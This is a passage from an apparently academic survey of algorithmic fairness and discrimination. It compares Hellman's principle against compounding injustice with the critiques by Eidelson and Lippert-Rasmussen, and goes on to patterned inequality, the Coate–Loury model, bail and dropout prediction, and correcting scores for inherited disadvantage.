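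In the indirect case, it is hard to tell who the victims are. In the lender example, discrimination caused the entire gap in earnings, so without it group B would presumably have had 800 high earners, as A does. If so, 400 of B's 600 low earners owe their low income to discrimination, and the other 200 would have earned little anyway. Refusing a loan compounds an injustice only for the 400, but the lender's records do not show who they are. Hellman's account allows for this uncertainty. As Eidelson explains it, the more closely race correlates with a test score, the more likely it is that any given Black applicant whom the test excludes is suffering this wrong. In the lender example, each low earner in B who is refused has a two in three chance of suffering it.

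Better data would not remove the problem, because the lender's records are already accurate. A rule that people with the same risk must get the same treatment, which some computer scientists call *individual fairness*, would not remove it either. Amy is more likely to die during the policy than other women, so the rule permits the higher price. Hellman therefore wants researchers to look explicitly for attributes that predict well and exclude fewer people from disadvantaged groups. She argues that if machine learning can find them, predictions should lose little accuracy, and that a large loss would show that using the data risks compounding a good deal of injustice. A large loss would not show this by itself, because accuracy would fall by the same amount if the group difference had an innocent cause.

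An idea close to the indirect case also appears in the debate about what makes an attribute a proxy. On one account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an attribute is a proxy for race if it picks out the people it does because of past injustice against a racial group. Postcodes would qualify in the United States, because housing discrimination helped to determine who lives where. On a narrower account, an attribute is a proxy only if it predicts solely because of its link with race, which would exclude postcodes because they also track wealth. Income, which the lender uses, would likewise be a proxy on the first account but not on the second.

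### How much the reason weighs

Hellman calls her claim relatively modest, and one of her examples shows how easily other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose victims of abuse are more likely to become abusive, and someone's partner was abused and is now abusive. Leaving him because of his violence would add to the harm he has suffered. Hellman thinks the danger to the person leaving clearly matters more. His history still counts, perhaps as a reason to give him time to seek help.

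She thinks the principle takes priority in Amy's case, and that the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary rate and spread the cost over its other customers. Competition may make this hard without a law that binds every insurer. She is less definite about Aliyah and Darnell. The answer depends on the job and the consequences of hiring someone less qualified. The principle may help only applicants who fall just short of what the employer or lender requires.

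The lender in the example could accept Hellman's principle, give it some weight and still refuse all 600 low earners in B, because they score 60%, well below the 80% threshold. Hellman admits that the principle may not transform practice. She values it partly because it explains why many people think an employer or a university should prefer a slightly less qualified applicant from a historically disadvantaged group. She also holds that it matters morally to recognise the reason the principle gives, even when something else overrides it.

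The principle fits parts of discrimination law well. An employer whose test disproportionately excludes Black applicants has to show a business necessity, roughly as one would expect if compounding an injustice were wrong unless something important justified it. According to Eidelson, Hellman also uses the principle to explain the US Supreme Court's sex discrimination decisions. In *Reed v. Reed*, the Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of estates. Men in Idaho in 1970 may well have known more about business on average, but only because society had steered women away from it. The Court has been more tolerant of distinctions based on biological differences such as pregnancy, where there may be no earlier injustice to compound.

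In *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, the Court recognised a claim of indirect sex discrimination against a minimum height for prison guards. Injustice did not cause the difference in height between women and men, so a height requirement does not compound an injustice. Hellman accepts that her principle does not cover some indirect discrimination, so it can be only part of the justification for the law against it.

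### Brett and the difference between injustice and misfortune

Hellman herself raises a difficulty, using the case of Brett. He grew up in a family where crime was common, and his father and older brother are in prison. At 18 he commits a crime and goes to prison too. The state later considers him for parole, and the data suggest that people with criminal relatives reoffend more often. Hellman gives COMPAS as an example of a tool that uses such information.

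Brett's family background is a misfortune, but it may not have come from anyone wronging him. Some people will still think the state should not hold it against him. Hellman says they may be right, and that there may be a reason to avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice. She defends only the principle about injustice because she is more confident of it.

This concession weakens her argument more than she suggests. She holds that the insurer's treatment of Amy is wrong because it involves the insurer in someone else's wrongdoing. That explanation cannot apply to Brett, because his case has no wrongdoing for the parole board to become involved in. If holding his family against him is unfair, it must be for some other reason, such as that people should not be disadvantaged by bad luck they did not choose. Amy did not choose her bad luck either, so the same reason may explain much of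 what seems wrong in her case.

### Eidelson's subtraction

Eidelson argues that other moral concerns fully explain what seems wrong in Hellman's examples. He identifies these concerns and asks whether the wrong she describes remains once they are set aside.

He begins with concern for people who are badly off through no fault of their own, which he calls *prioritarian regard*. Amy is already worse off than most of the insurer's customers, and the higher premium makes her worse off still. This would be a reason against the premium even if Hellman's principle were false. Unlike her principle, it does not depend on the insurer's reason for the premium or on whether the new burden results from the old one, and it applies to misfortune as much as to injustice. If the insurer charged Amy more for a hereditary illness, the concern would be just as strong, but Hellman's principle would not apply.

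Eidelson seems right about this, and the point weakens the support Hellman gets from her examples. Amy, Aliyah and Darnell are all badly off as well as wronged, so a reader who sympathises with them may be responding to either fact.

Eidelson next considers people who exploit an injustice. He quotes Patrick Shin, who objects to employers using race or sex as a statistical stand-in for some deficiency in applicants. Shin argues that even when the statistics are correct, the employer profits from a correlation that arose from the injustice discrimination law is meant to end. Eidelson grants that this seems wrong and asks why, apart from the harm to the badly off. He answers that the employer expresses a kind of comfort with the injustice. An insurer that uses domestic violence as just another pricing variable likewise seems to treat the violence as tolerable. Victims have more reason to see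 it that way if they already suspect that powerful people do not take such violence seriously.

To show that this wrong is distinct from compounding, Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about Black candidates that is true only because of racism in the United States. The employer has not worsened any injustice she suffered, yet Eidelson feels the same unease as in Hellman's cases.

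The example shows that exploiting an injustice can be objectionable without adding to a victim's earlier harm, but it is less clear that expression explains Amy's case. Eidelson himself says that an insurer can condemn abuse and still recognise its bearing on risk. If the insurer condemned abuse publicly, gave money to shelters and explained its prices with evident regret, it would be much harder to read those prices as acceptance of domestic violence. Anyone who thinks that Amy would still have a stronger complaint than an equally unlucky customer with a hereditary illness needs an explanation other than expression.

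Eidelson then turns to criteria that would be useful even if the injustice had never occurred. Hellman had discussed a state that uses a model to release prisoners early if they are unlikely to reoffend. A history of child abuse predicts reoffending, and she thinks the state has a strong reason to leave it out of the model. In Eidelson's version of the case, the state gives prisoners a personality test that measures their propensity for violence. Child abuse makes violence more likely by affecting an aspect of personality that the test measures, and that aspect would matter even in a world without child abuse. One prisoner fails the test but would have passed if nobody had abused him. Eidelson thinks that even someone who objects to the use of abuse history should not have the same objection to the test. The state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally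 dangerous and equally responsible for his situation.

Eidelson treats the robbed shop the same way. Suppose the new business belongs to a company that opens wherever demand is unmet. The company could make an exception and let the robbed shop recover, but he would regard that as charity to which the shop is not entitled, and probably as misdirected charity, since other people need the money more.

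Hellman can answer that the state and the company are still using the *effects* of a wrong against its victim. Eidelson replies that this is true only in a morally irrelevant sense. The idea of mixing one's agency with a wrong has force when a person's reasons somehow concern the wrong. A parole board that looks for a violent personality does not care where the personality came from, and may not know. It resembles someone who knowingly worsens a victim's situation for reasons unrelated to the injustice, which Hellman does not count as compounding.

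The last concern is that accurate selection keeps racial and other visible inequalities in place. Eidelson bases his own view on this concern, which applies even to employers who use criteria, such as skill, that would matter in any society. He says that once all these concerns are counted, it is not a separate wrong to act on a fact that an earlier injustice produced.

If he is right, Hellman's principle hardly applies to many predictive models. Even in a society where nobody had suffered injustice, criminal history would predict reoffending and employment history would predict job performance. The objection based on exploitation would cover only attributes whose predictive value depends on the injustice, as in Hellman's direct case, and so would not cover income in the lender example.

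### Whether the examples support the conclusion

Replacing abuse history with a personality test, as Eidelson proposes, changes more than he intends. A model that uses abuse history lowers the prospects of every abused prisoner, including those whom the abuse did not make violent. The test identifies only prisoners who have the dangerous personality. Switching to the test therefore removes a complaint about being judged by a group average, as well as any complaint about the state's involvement in the abuse. People may object less to the test simply because it is fairer to peaceful victims. Isolating the point in dispute requires comparing two prisoners who fail the test by the same margin, one because of abuse and the other because of an illness. Eidelson thinks the state has no extra reason to favour the first, but Hellman's principle implies that it does.

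His verdict in the shop case, that the robbed competitor has no moral entitlement to be left alone, is compatible with Hellman's claim. She says only that the company has a reason to leave the competitor alone, which its other reasons might easily outweigh. Her claim is modest enough to avoid many counterexamples, but this also makes it hard to test, because in almost any case where the action seems permissible she can say that the reason was present but too weak.

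The comparison with someone who acts for unrelated reasons raises a stronger objection. Two companies might open near the robbed shop, both knowing about the robbery and both taking the same number of customers from it. One opens because the neighbourhood has unmet demand, which exists because the robbery left the old shop unable to serve everyone. The other opens because its owner lives nearby. By Hellman's definition, only the first company compounds the injustice. Yet it is hard to see why it should be more responsible for the added harm, since neither company cares about the robbery as such.

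Hellman could avoid this result by requiring that a person act on an effect of injustice *because* it is an effect of injustice. Neither Aliyah's employer nor the lender would then violate the principle. Hellman could instead drop the second condition and object whenever someone knowingly adds to the harm of an injustice. Both companies would then have a reason to stay away, but the principle would differ little from a general concern for victims. Her position lies between these two, and Eidelson challenges her to justify stopping there.

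### Lippert-Rasmussen's duty of proportionality

Lippert-Rasmussen shares Eidelson's doubts but gives past injustice a larger role. In an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), he imagines that unjust pressure leads women to take longer parental leave than men, and that employers then prefer male applicants because of the statistics. These employers compound the injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that many such cases involve a breach of some moral duty, but he doubts that it is a duty not to compound injustice. He thinks it may instead be a duty not to make people who are already unjustly badly off even worse off, which would apply in largely the same cases.

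Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, calls the alternative to Hellman's view the *proportionality duty*. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, their introduction to the same journal issue, describe it as a duty not to disproportionately disadvantage a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. Lippert-Rasmussen's main objection to Hellman is that a person can compound an injustice without disrespecting the victim, and that when such an action is wrong, the proportionality duty fully explains why. On this view, if a tool such as COMPAS wrongs Black Americans by compounding injustice, it does so either through disrespect or by breaching that duty.

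"Disproportionately" could mean out of proportion to what the decision achieves or to what other groups bear. On the first reading, the lender would have to ask whether avoiding 240 defaults in group B is worth turning away 360 people there who would have repaid. On the second, it would compare the shares of reliable applicants it refuses, which are half in B and only 14% in A. The lender can do both calculations without knowing why any particular applicant has a low income.

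Lippert-Rasmussen also distinguishes several versions of the duty not to compound injustice, and argues that algorithmic decisions rarely breach some of them. This would plausibly be true of a version that people breach only when the injustice itself is their reason for a decision. Few lenders would decide for that reason, and a lender who bought a score built from hundreds of attributes might not know which of them had counted against an applicant.

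The difference from Eidelson appears in Brett's case. Eidelson's concern for the badly off covers Brett, since he did not choose his family. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty covers people who are *unjustly* worse off, and Brett may be merely unlucky. So Lippert-Rasmussen keeps Hellman's idea that past injustice changes what others owe the victim. What he gives up is the requirement that the new harm be connected to the old injustice. The views give different verdicts when the cases vary:

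| Case | Hellman's principle | Concern for the badly off | Objection to exploiting injustice | Duty to the unjustly worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy pays more because of the abuse | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Amy pays more because of a hereditary illness | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Aliyah loses a job because she lacks skills | Applies | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
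| Brett is denied parole because of his family | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The wealthy immigrant loses a job because of a racial average | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| A rich man loses a job because he lacks a skill that a prejudiced teacher refused to teach him | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |

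The rich man's case comes closest to isolating what Hellman adds, because he is better off than nearly everyone and the employer wants the skill for ordinary reasons. If the employer has even a small reason to overlook his lack of the skill, and would not have that reason for a rich applicant who had never bothered to learn it, then the source of a disadvantage matters in its own right. If the employer has no such reason, her critics' explanation is sufficient.

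In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen says that the duty not to add to the harm of people who are already unjustly worse off explains the intuitions better than Hellman's duty does, "perhaps" together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. This second duty sounds much like Hellman's second condition, so if the explanation needs it, part of her account remains.

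### Hellman's reply

Hellman replied to Eidelson in the same volume of the *American Journal of Law and Equality*. She agrees that inequality along lines such as race is harmful and that this harm is an important reason not to entrench it, but she denies that the harm fully explains what is troubling about algorithmic prediction. As Eidelson reports, Hellman maintains that compounding an injustice is wrong in itself, apart from anything the action might express, and suggests that their intuitions may differ on this point. She invites readers to consult their own intuitions.

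Eidelson accepts the invitation but wants readers to examine general principles as well as particular cases, and to ask whether the distinctions a principle relies on are plausible in themselves. This demand is fair, though it affects the two sides unequally. Hellman has to explain why responsibility should depend on whether an actor's reason happens to be an effect of the injustice, as with the two companies near the robbed shop. Eidelson has to explain why Amy's complaint should disappear if the insurer made clear how much it deplored the abuse. People judge the cases of the two prisoners and the rich man by intuition, and neither side has an argument that should persuade someone who judges them differently.

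Hellman has not withdrawn the principle, and the 2023 published version of *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* states it in almost the same words as the 2020 draft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing her work up to 2024, describes it as a reason not to carry an injustice forward, or into other domains, when dealing with its victims. The mention of other domains suggests a different defence: violence at home should not also determine what Amy pays for insurance, and a bad school should not also determine whether Aliyah can find work. This defence would not depend on the insurer's or employer's reasons, so Eidelson's argument about reasons would not apply to it. But on this defence, a business that opened near the robbed shop for unrelated reasons would also carry the injustice forward, and Hellman would have to give up her claim that the business does not do the kind of thing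 she condemns.

The dispute also affects whom the lender should try to help. Hellman's reason covers the 400 low earners in B who would have earned more without discrimination. Concern for the badly off covers all 800 low earners in both groups, if none of them is to blame for being poor. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty also protects high earners in B who are unjustly worse off in other ways, if the lender refuses them for reasons unrelated to income.

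## The view that what matters is the inequality the decisions leave behind

Eidelson's own concern is that approving 80% of group A and 40% of group B is likely to widen the wealth gap between them. He uses the term *patterned inequality* for inequality in resources, opportunities or status that follows socially visible lines such as race or sex. He thinks it does harm that other inequalities do not. He argues that it causes a great deal of misery and injustice, and that accurate selection on merit keeps it going. Lenders, employers and public bodies therefore have a reason to depart from accurate selection, even if they have judged every individual correctly.

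### Why a pattern does extra harm

Eidelson holds that a country where most poor people belong to one racial group has a worse problem than a country with equally many poor people spread across racial groups in proportion to their size. To explain why, Eidelson draws on work by Elizabeth Anderson, Glenn Loury and others about Black Americans.

In the second country, race becomes a clue to things that employers and landlords cannot easily see, such as skill or savings. They start to rely on it, the people they judge adjust their plans in response, and the original correlation survives or grows. Poverty also does more damage when poor people mostly know other poor people. Someone in a segregated neighbourhood who loses a job has fewer friends who can recommend them for another, and less to pass on to their children. Finally, a stigmatised group gets less sympathy. Eidelson contrasts the American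 response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

The account fits sex less closely, since women do not live apart from men or pass their sex on as a family trait, but stereotypes and people's responses to them work in a similar way. Eidelson summarises these mechanisms but does not estimate how large their effects are. How strong a reason they give a lender is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could differ between groups and countries.

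### Why a perfect predictor would still be open to objection

Even a lender with perfect foresight would leave a gap of 12 percentage points between the two groups' approval rates. On Eidelson's view, this gap is still objectionable because it sustains the pattern of inequality. Real predictions make the inequality worse, because members of a disadvantaged group who will do well tend to resemble other successful people less. A process that picks the people it rates most likely to succeed therefore passes over many of them.

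Hedden's coin example does not count against this argument, because the rooms in it have no social meaning. A gap between rooms would not affect whom people marry, where they live or their job prospects. Race and sex do affect these things, so a gap between groups can matter even if no individual prediction is unfair.

Eidelson accepts that centuries of oppression produced racial inequality in the United States, but says the case for reducing it would be just as strong if the same conditions had arisen without injustice. The lender would therefore not need to find out which of B's low earners earn less because of discrimination. The argument also applies to some rules that Hellman's principle does not cover, such as a minimum height that keeps women out of a traditionally male job.

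The condition "the same facts" is hard to meet, however, because it includes the social meanings attached to a group. A pattern that arose innocently would probably not carry the stigma that slavery and segregation left. So history may still explain why one pattern is more harmful than another, even if a lender who knows how harmful the pattern is can ignore where it came from.

### Expectations that make themselves true

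In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model two groups that start out identical but end up with different skill levels only because employers expect them to differ. Employers want to promote workers who have paid for training. They cannot see who has trained, but they know each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test.

To illustrate the model, suppose promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training varies evenly across workers from nothing to $10,000. An employer gains $10,000 by promoting a trained worker and loses $30,000 by promoting an untrained one, so it promotes only workers who are at least 75% likely to have trained. Of the trained workers, 40% pass the test and 60% get an unclear result. Of the untrained, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. Employers believe that 80% of group A and 40% of group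 B have trained. The results for every 100 workers in each group are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who train | 80 | 40 |
| Unclear test results | 52 | 36 |
| of which from trained workers | 48 (92%) | 24 (67%) |
| Employer's response to an unclear result | Promote | Refuse |
| Workers promoted | 84 | 16 |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |

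Training raises the chance of promotion by 80 percentage points in A, which makes it worth $8,000, and 80% of workers can train for less than that. In B it raises the chance by only 40 points and is worth $4,000, so only 40% train. Both of the employers' beliefs turn out to be true. A statistical model fitted to their records would correctly predict that workers from B are less likely to be skilled, although the two groups have the same abilities and face the same costs.

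Employers lose from this too. They earn $680,000 per 100 workers in A and $160,000 in B. But Coate and Loury point out that no single employer can break the cycle, because workers decide whether to train before they know who will employ them.

The example also shows why error rates can matter to someone who cares only about results. Workers gain from training to the extent that it raises their chance of promotion, and the employer's false negative and false positive rates determine how much it does. If those rates are the same for both groups, both have the same incentive to train. Patty and Penn, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), note that research on algorithmic fairness usually treats the predicted trait as fixed, whereas in models like this one it depends partly on how the decision-maker behaves. They also describe a model of criminal sentencing by Jung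 and colleagues, in which a court that ignores group membership equalises error rates and minimises crime, even though group membership is informative. The advice to use race whenever it improves accuracy looks weaker if using it changes what people do.

The model shows that self-confirming stereotypes are possible, but not that they explain any actual gap in skills. Patty and Penn point out that such models also do not explain why employers and workers attach their expectations to one trait rather than another. Past injustice is an obvious candidate. If employers once refused to promote anyone from B, workers in B had no reason to train, and low expectations of them could persist after the refusals ended.

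### What detention does to the people detained

Predictions in criminal justice raise the same possibility more directly, because jailing a defendant as a bad risk may worsen that person's prospects. Comparing detained and released defendants would not show this, since judges detain the people they already consider risky. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) instead uses court and tax records from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County, where defendants came before bail judges more or less at random and some judges were much stricter than others. Differences in later outcomes between the strict and lenient judges' defendants therefore reflect the effect of detention on people whom some judges would detain and others would release.

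Release lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer defendants pleaded guilty. It raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about 9 points. Detention had no net effect on crime, because it prevented some offences while people were in jail but led to more offending afterwards. In another study, Heaton and colleagues found that, among people charged with minor offences, detention made new charges within 18 months of the bail hearing more likely.

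The evidence on whether detention increases crime overall is mixed, but detention clearly harms defendants in ways that affect later risk assessments. A conviction and a period without work both count against a person when they are next assessed. If a tool flags Black defendants more often and judges detain those it flags, the harm will fall more heavily on Black defendants, and the gap between racial groups' scores will widen.

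### Keeping the prediction and changing the response

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson argues that critics of risk assessment are trying to fix the wrong thing. They want to remove inputs that correlate with race, adjust the scores until the groups match, or return to human judgement. But any prediction projects the past into the future, and judges rely on much the same facts as the tools do, but less consistently and in ways that are harder to inspect. She compares prediction to a mirror, and says that bending or discarding it doesn't change the inequality it reflects.

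She proposes keeping an accurate prediction of serious crime but changing what officials do with it. By default, people with high scores would get help, such as housing, job training, drug treatment or the return of a suspended driving licence. She argues that blame can justify punishment, but risk is only an estimate of what will happen if nobody intervenes, so officials should respond with the least burdensome measure that prevents the harm. Since risk of arrest and crime is concentrated in disadvantaged communities, restraining people for being high-risk adds to the disadvantage that produced the risk.

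The proposal would change what the COMPAS figures mean. ProPublica complained that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white defendants. If a flag led to help, these people would have received help they did not strictly need, which is much less serious than unnecessary jail. The opposite error, giving a low score to someone who went on to reoffend, would matter more, because those defendants would have missed out on help. That error was more common among white defendants. The error rates would remain unequal, but the errors would do less harm, and the harm would fall on different people.

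Mayson would still allow detention for the few people who pose an acute threat, which is her answer to the charge that her proposal is naive about dangerous people. For everyone else, she says, there is little evidence that monitoring works better than support. She cites an estimate by Patrick Sharkey and colleagues that ten more community organisations per 100,000 residents reduce the murder rate by 9%. She worries more that the support won't be delivered in practice. Under focused deterrence, a policing strategy, officers are supposed to offer high-risk people social support as well as threaten them with harsher punishment, but the support tends to disappear. An agency that adopted her proposal without money for services would be left with a list of people it considers dangerous.

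### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools already use predictions to direct help. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates how likely middle-school students are to finish high school on time, and labels them low, moderate or high risk. Teachers and counsellors see the labels and decide what to do. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data.

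The system sorted students accurately by risk, but it is unclear whether it helped them. To find out, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the line between two risk labels. These students are nearly alike apart from the label, so any difference in their graduation rates is probably due to it. The higher-risk label may have raised graduation by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. The weak result might reflect the help that schools offered more than the scores, because the state did not prescribe what schools should do for flagged students.

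The researchers then found that the state could direct help just as efficiently without individual scores, using only facts about students' surroundings, such as their school and district. Dropping out in Wisconsin is so closely tied to the inequalities between schools and districts that a student's own record adds little for this purpose. Their argument holds even if the individual predictions are very accurate and the help works.

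This weakens the case for scoring individuals in order to help them, but it fits the broader aim of reducing patterned inequality. Telling teachers that particular children will probably fail could lower their expectations of those children, and a state that supports whole schools does not have to do so. Mayson also allows for this approach, and suggests that risk tools could identify areas that need investment in schools, jobs and housing. Whether the Wisconsin result carries over to bail or lending depends on how much risk in those settings varies between places rather than between people in the same place.

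Allocating help by risk can also misdirect it, because the people most likely to have a bad outcome are not always those who would benefit most from help. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, imagines two students who are both likely to leave college, one because the work is too hard and the other to run a funded start-up. Academic counselling would help the first much more. Narayanan also questions the usual assumption that officials have a fixed budget to ration by need. Collecting data and building a model cost money, and research by Perdomo and others finds that under certain conditions an agency does more good by spending that money on helping more people, even if it then identifies the neediest slightly less well.

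### What the question about the algorithm leaves out

Some critics conclude that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a poor way to pursue equality. Green (2021), in *Impossibility of What?*, distinguishes a *formal* approach, which examines how an algorithm treats people in a single decision, from a *substantive* approach, which starts from the social hierarchy surrounding that decision. Reformers taking the substantive approach first ask what sustains the hierarchy, then which reforms would weaken it, and only then whether an algorithm could help.

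Green agrees with Eidelson that much of the injustice comes from accurate predictions, and uses the point to reinterpret the impossibility results. The mathematics shows that one decision cannot satisfy two definitions of fairness when base rates differ, but not that a society has to choose between them, because a society can change the base rates or make the decision matter less. In the lender example, a public grant for people who cannot get a loan would make a wrongful refusal less damaging without changing any error rate. Green uses this reasoning to oppose pretrial risk assessment, whereas Mayson would keep it for other purposes. They disagree partly about whether courts with a risk score can be trusted to respond with support.

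In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) object to the procedure itself. Procedural justice requires decision-makers to treat relevantly similar cases alike. They argue that in a structurally unjust society, an algorithm on its own has too crude a model of which cases are similar. Two applicants with the same income and credit history may have faced very different obstacles, and deciding whether that matters takes human deliberation. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want officials to question a score, look for more information, and sometimes withhold judgement. Mayson's comparison with human judgement is a challenge to this advice, since officials have biases of their own. Human review will help only if reviewers notice relevant differences more often than they treat irrelevant ones as relevant.

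In Kentucky, human discretion changed the racial effect of a risk tool. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson, who found that introducing the tool benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Within the same county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, which an audit of the tool's scores would have missed.

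Narayanan's other examples are of harms that comparing groups cannot reveal. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have not let independent auditors test whether it predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one product that scores applicants from video found that adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score. A tool like this could treat every racial group equally and still waste applicants' time and demean them. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so poorer people bear more of the burden, but a fairness measure applied to a single system would not show this.

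This view leaves open how far an institution should go in correcting a pattern. In 2016 Amazon used cost to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an area the service covered. Narayanan considers the result unjust but doubts that scholars can determine how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should remedy. He argues that the public has to settle that through politics, and most Americans do not favour redistribution. Eidelson faces the same problem, because he gives institutions a reason to reduce patterned inequality but does not say how much accuracy they should give up to do so.

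A fair score still matters, although the structural critics are right that it guarantees little. A lender has to approve or refuse its current applicants before anyone has reformed the schools or the labour market. Critics sometimes suggest that small improvements to algorithms delay deeper reform, and Narayanan admits that this is hard to test.

### Individuals, outsiders and remedies that backfire

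On Eidelson's account, an applicant from B should get more favourable treatment because her success would improve the pattern. She may feel that this makes her an instrument of someone else's social aim, and an applicant from A who loses a place to her may feel the same. Eidelson replies that a pattern consists of individuals, and that the reason for changing it is the good the change does them. He accepts that his argument does not rest on a personal wrong to rejected applicants, though he thinks some discrimination wrongs them in other ways. He also does not think that merit gives anyone a claim independent of what an institution is for. He defines merit as the attributes that serve the purpose of having unequal positions.

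This answers the applicant from A better than the applicant from B. A medical school may prefer students who will work in rural areas, and few would say it uses them merely as instruments. But many people think a lender who refuses a reliable applicant from B owes her something, and the pattern's harm to society does not explain why. Eidelson can appeal to his separate concern for people who are badly off through no fault of their own, but only if the applicant is badly off.

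People outside the pattern have a different complaint. The 200 low earners in A are as poor as those in B and repay equally often. Yet approving them would do nothing to reduce the gap between the groups, whereas a rich applicant from B might improve the pattern a great deal by reaching a senior post. Eidelson grants that others are just as badly off and get no similar aid. He says they are left out only because helping them would not reduce patterned inequality, not because they deserve less. This is a coherent defence of discrimination law, which has a limited purpose. It would be hard to accept as a complete guide for the lender, and needs to be combined with concern for the badly off.

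Finally, the argument fails wherever the remedy makes the pattern worse, as Eidelson acknowledges for easier mortgages that end in foreclosure. Coate and Loury show how a well-meant rule could do this. Suppose the law requires employers in the training example to promote equal shares of both groups, and B makes up less than about 19% of the workforce. The cheapest way to comply is to keep promoting 84% of A and raise B's rate to match. At first this means promoting two-thirds of the workers from B who fail the test. Training then adds little to their chances of promotion, so fewer of them train, and employers have to promote even more who fail. The share of B that trains settles at 20%, half of what it was before the rule. Workers from B hold far more of the good jobs than before, but the employers' low opinion of their skills is also more accurate, and most of the gains would disappear if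 the law lapsed.

Coate and Loury find that a rule of equal promotion eliminates the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. They also consider requiring employers to hold both groups to the same test standard, which would give both the same incentive to train, but they set this aside because a regulator cannot usually see everything an employer knows. The requirement would be easier to enforce where a recorded score alone decides who is promoted. They think rewarding workers directly for advancing is more reliable than pressing employers to promote them. In the example, a bonus of $3,000 for each promoted worker from B would raise the value of training from $4,000 to $5,200. More than half of B would then train, and employers who noticed would start promoting people with unclear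 results.

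## The view that the inherited part of an attribute should be subtracted

Without job discrimination, 400 of the 600 low earners in group B would have been high earners. A lender could try to score them on the income they would have had. More generally, a decision-maker could estimate how much of an attribute comes from an inherited disadvantage, subtract that part, and judge the person on what remains. The aim is to treat each applicant fairly, regardless of the effect on wider inequality.

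Economists and philosophers came to this view from the moral claim that people should be held responsible only for what they control. Computer scientists came to it from causal models, which they use to ask what a person's record would have been if the person had belonged to another group.

### Answering only for what a person controls

In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) accept the conservative criticism of egalitarians that making everyone equally well off fails to hold people responsible for their choices. Roemer's theory of equal opportunity is meant to meet this criticism. *Circumstances* are influences beyond a person's control, such as their parents' education, and *effort* is what the person chooses to do. People with the same circumstances form a *type*. In this theory, policy should remove inequality that comes from circumstances, but Roemer (2002) sees nothing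 morally bad in inequality that comes from differences in effort.

But circumstances also affect effort. Children whose parents left school early tend to leave early themselves, so years of schooling are a poor measure of how hard someone tried. Roemer therefore compares people only with others of their own type. Suppose someone whose parents left school early stayed for 12 years, longer than 80% of people with such parents, and a child of graduates stayed for 16 years, longer than 80% of the children of graduates. Roemer counts their efforts as equal, because each is responsible only for their place within their type and not for how long people of that type usually stay in school.

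Roemer designed the method to judge public policies such as income taxes, so using it to choose between applicants is an extension. The method corrects for circumstances whether or not they result from injustice, so it would correct for a childhood illness as well as a bad school. It would therefore help Brett, whose family background was a misfortune that Hellman's principle does not cover.

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, also makes control central, but only for criminal law, where the state uses force. She interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. On her account, the state may use a factor to predict crime only if people can deliberately control the factor and the state discloses that it uses it. If some people cannot avoid an extra burden, the practice must also benefit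 those same people by more than that burden.

In her view, control has to be real, not just possible in principle. She therefore rules out predictions based on poor schooling, an unstable family or living in a high-crime neighbourhood, since people have little chance of escaping these. She concludes that most current uses of risk tools for bail and street crime are unacceptable, though tools aimed at white-collar crime might be acceptable.

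Jorgensen discards such a factor, whereas Roemer would correct it. A rank within a type still shows whether a person did better or worse than others in the same position, and dropping the factor loses that information. Her rule could also exclude strong predictors. She cites research by Dressel and Farid in which a formula using only age and number of past convictions predicted rearrest at least as well as COMPAS. Her first condition appears to exclude age, because nobody controls it.

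### Two applicants for one job

To see what subtraction does, suppose an employer uses a test that measures job performance exactly, so that a person who scores *S* will perform at level *S*. Let *U* be the score a person would have had after attending an adequately funded school. Attending an underfunded school lowers a person's score by 10 points, so *S* = *U* − 10 for people who attended one and *S* = *U* for everyone else.

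One applicant comes from an underfunded school and scores 65. The other comes from a better school and scores 70. Adding back the 10 points raises the first applicant's score to 75, which puts that applicant ahead. Ranking the applicants within their groups gives the same result if *U* has the same distribution in both groups. The table assumes that *U* is spread evenly from 50 to 90 in each group.

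| | Underfunded school | Other school |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 65 | 70 |
| Corrected score | 75 | 70 |
| Share of own group with lower scores | 62.5% | 50% |
| Performance if hired | 65 | 70 |
| Performance after training that closes the gap | 75 | 70 |

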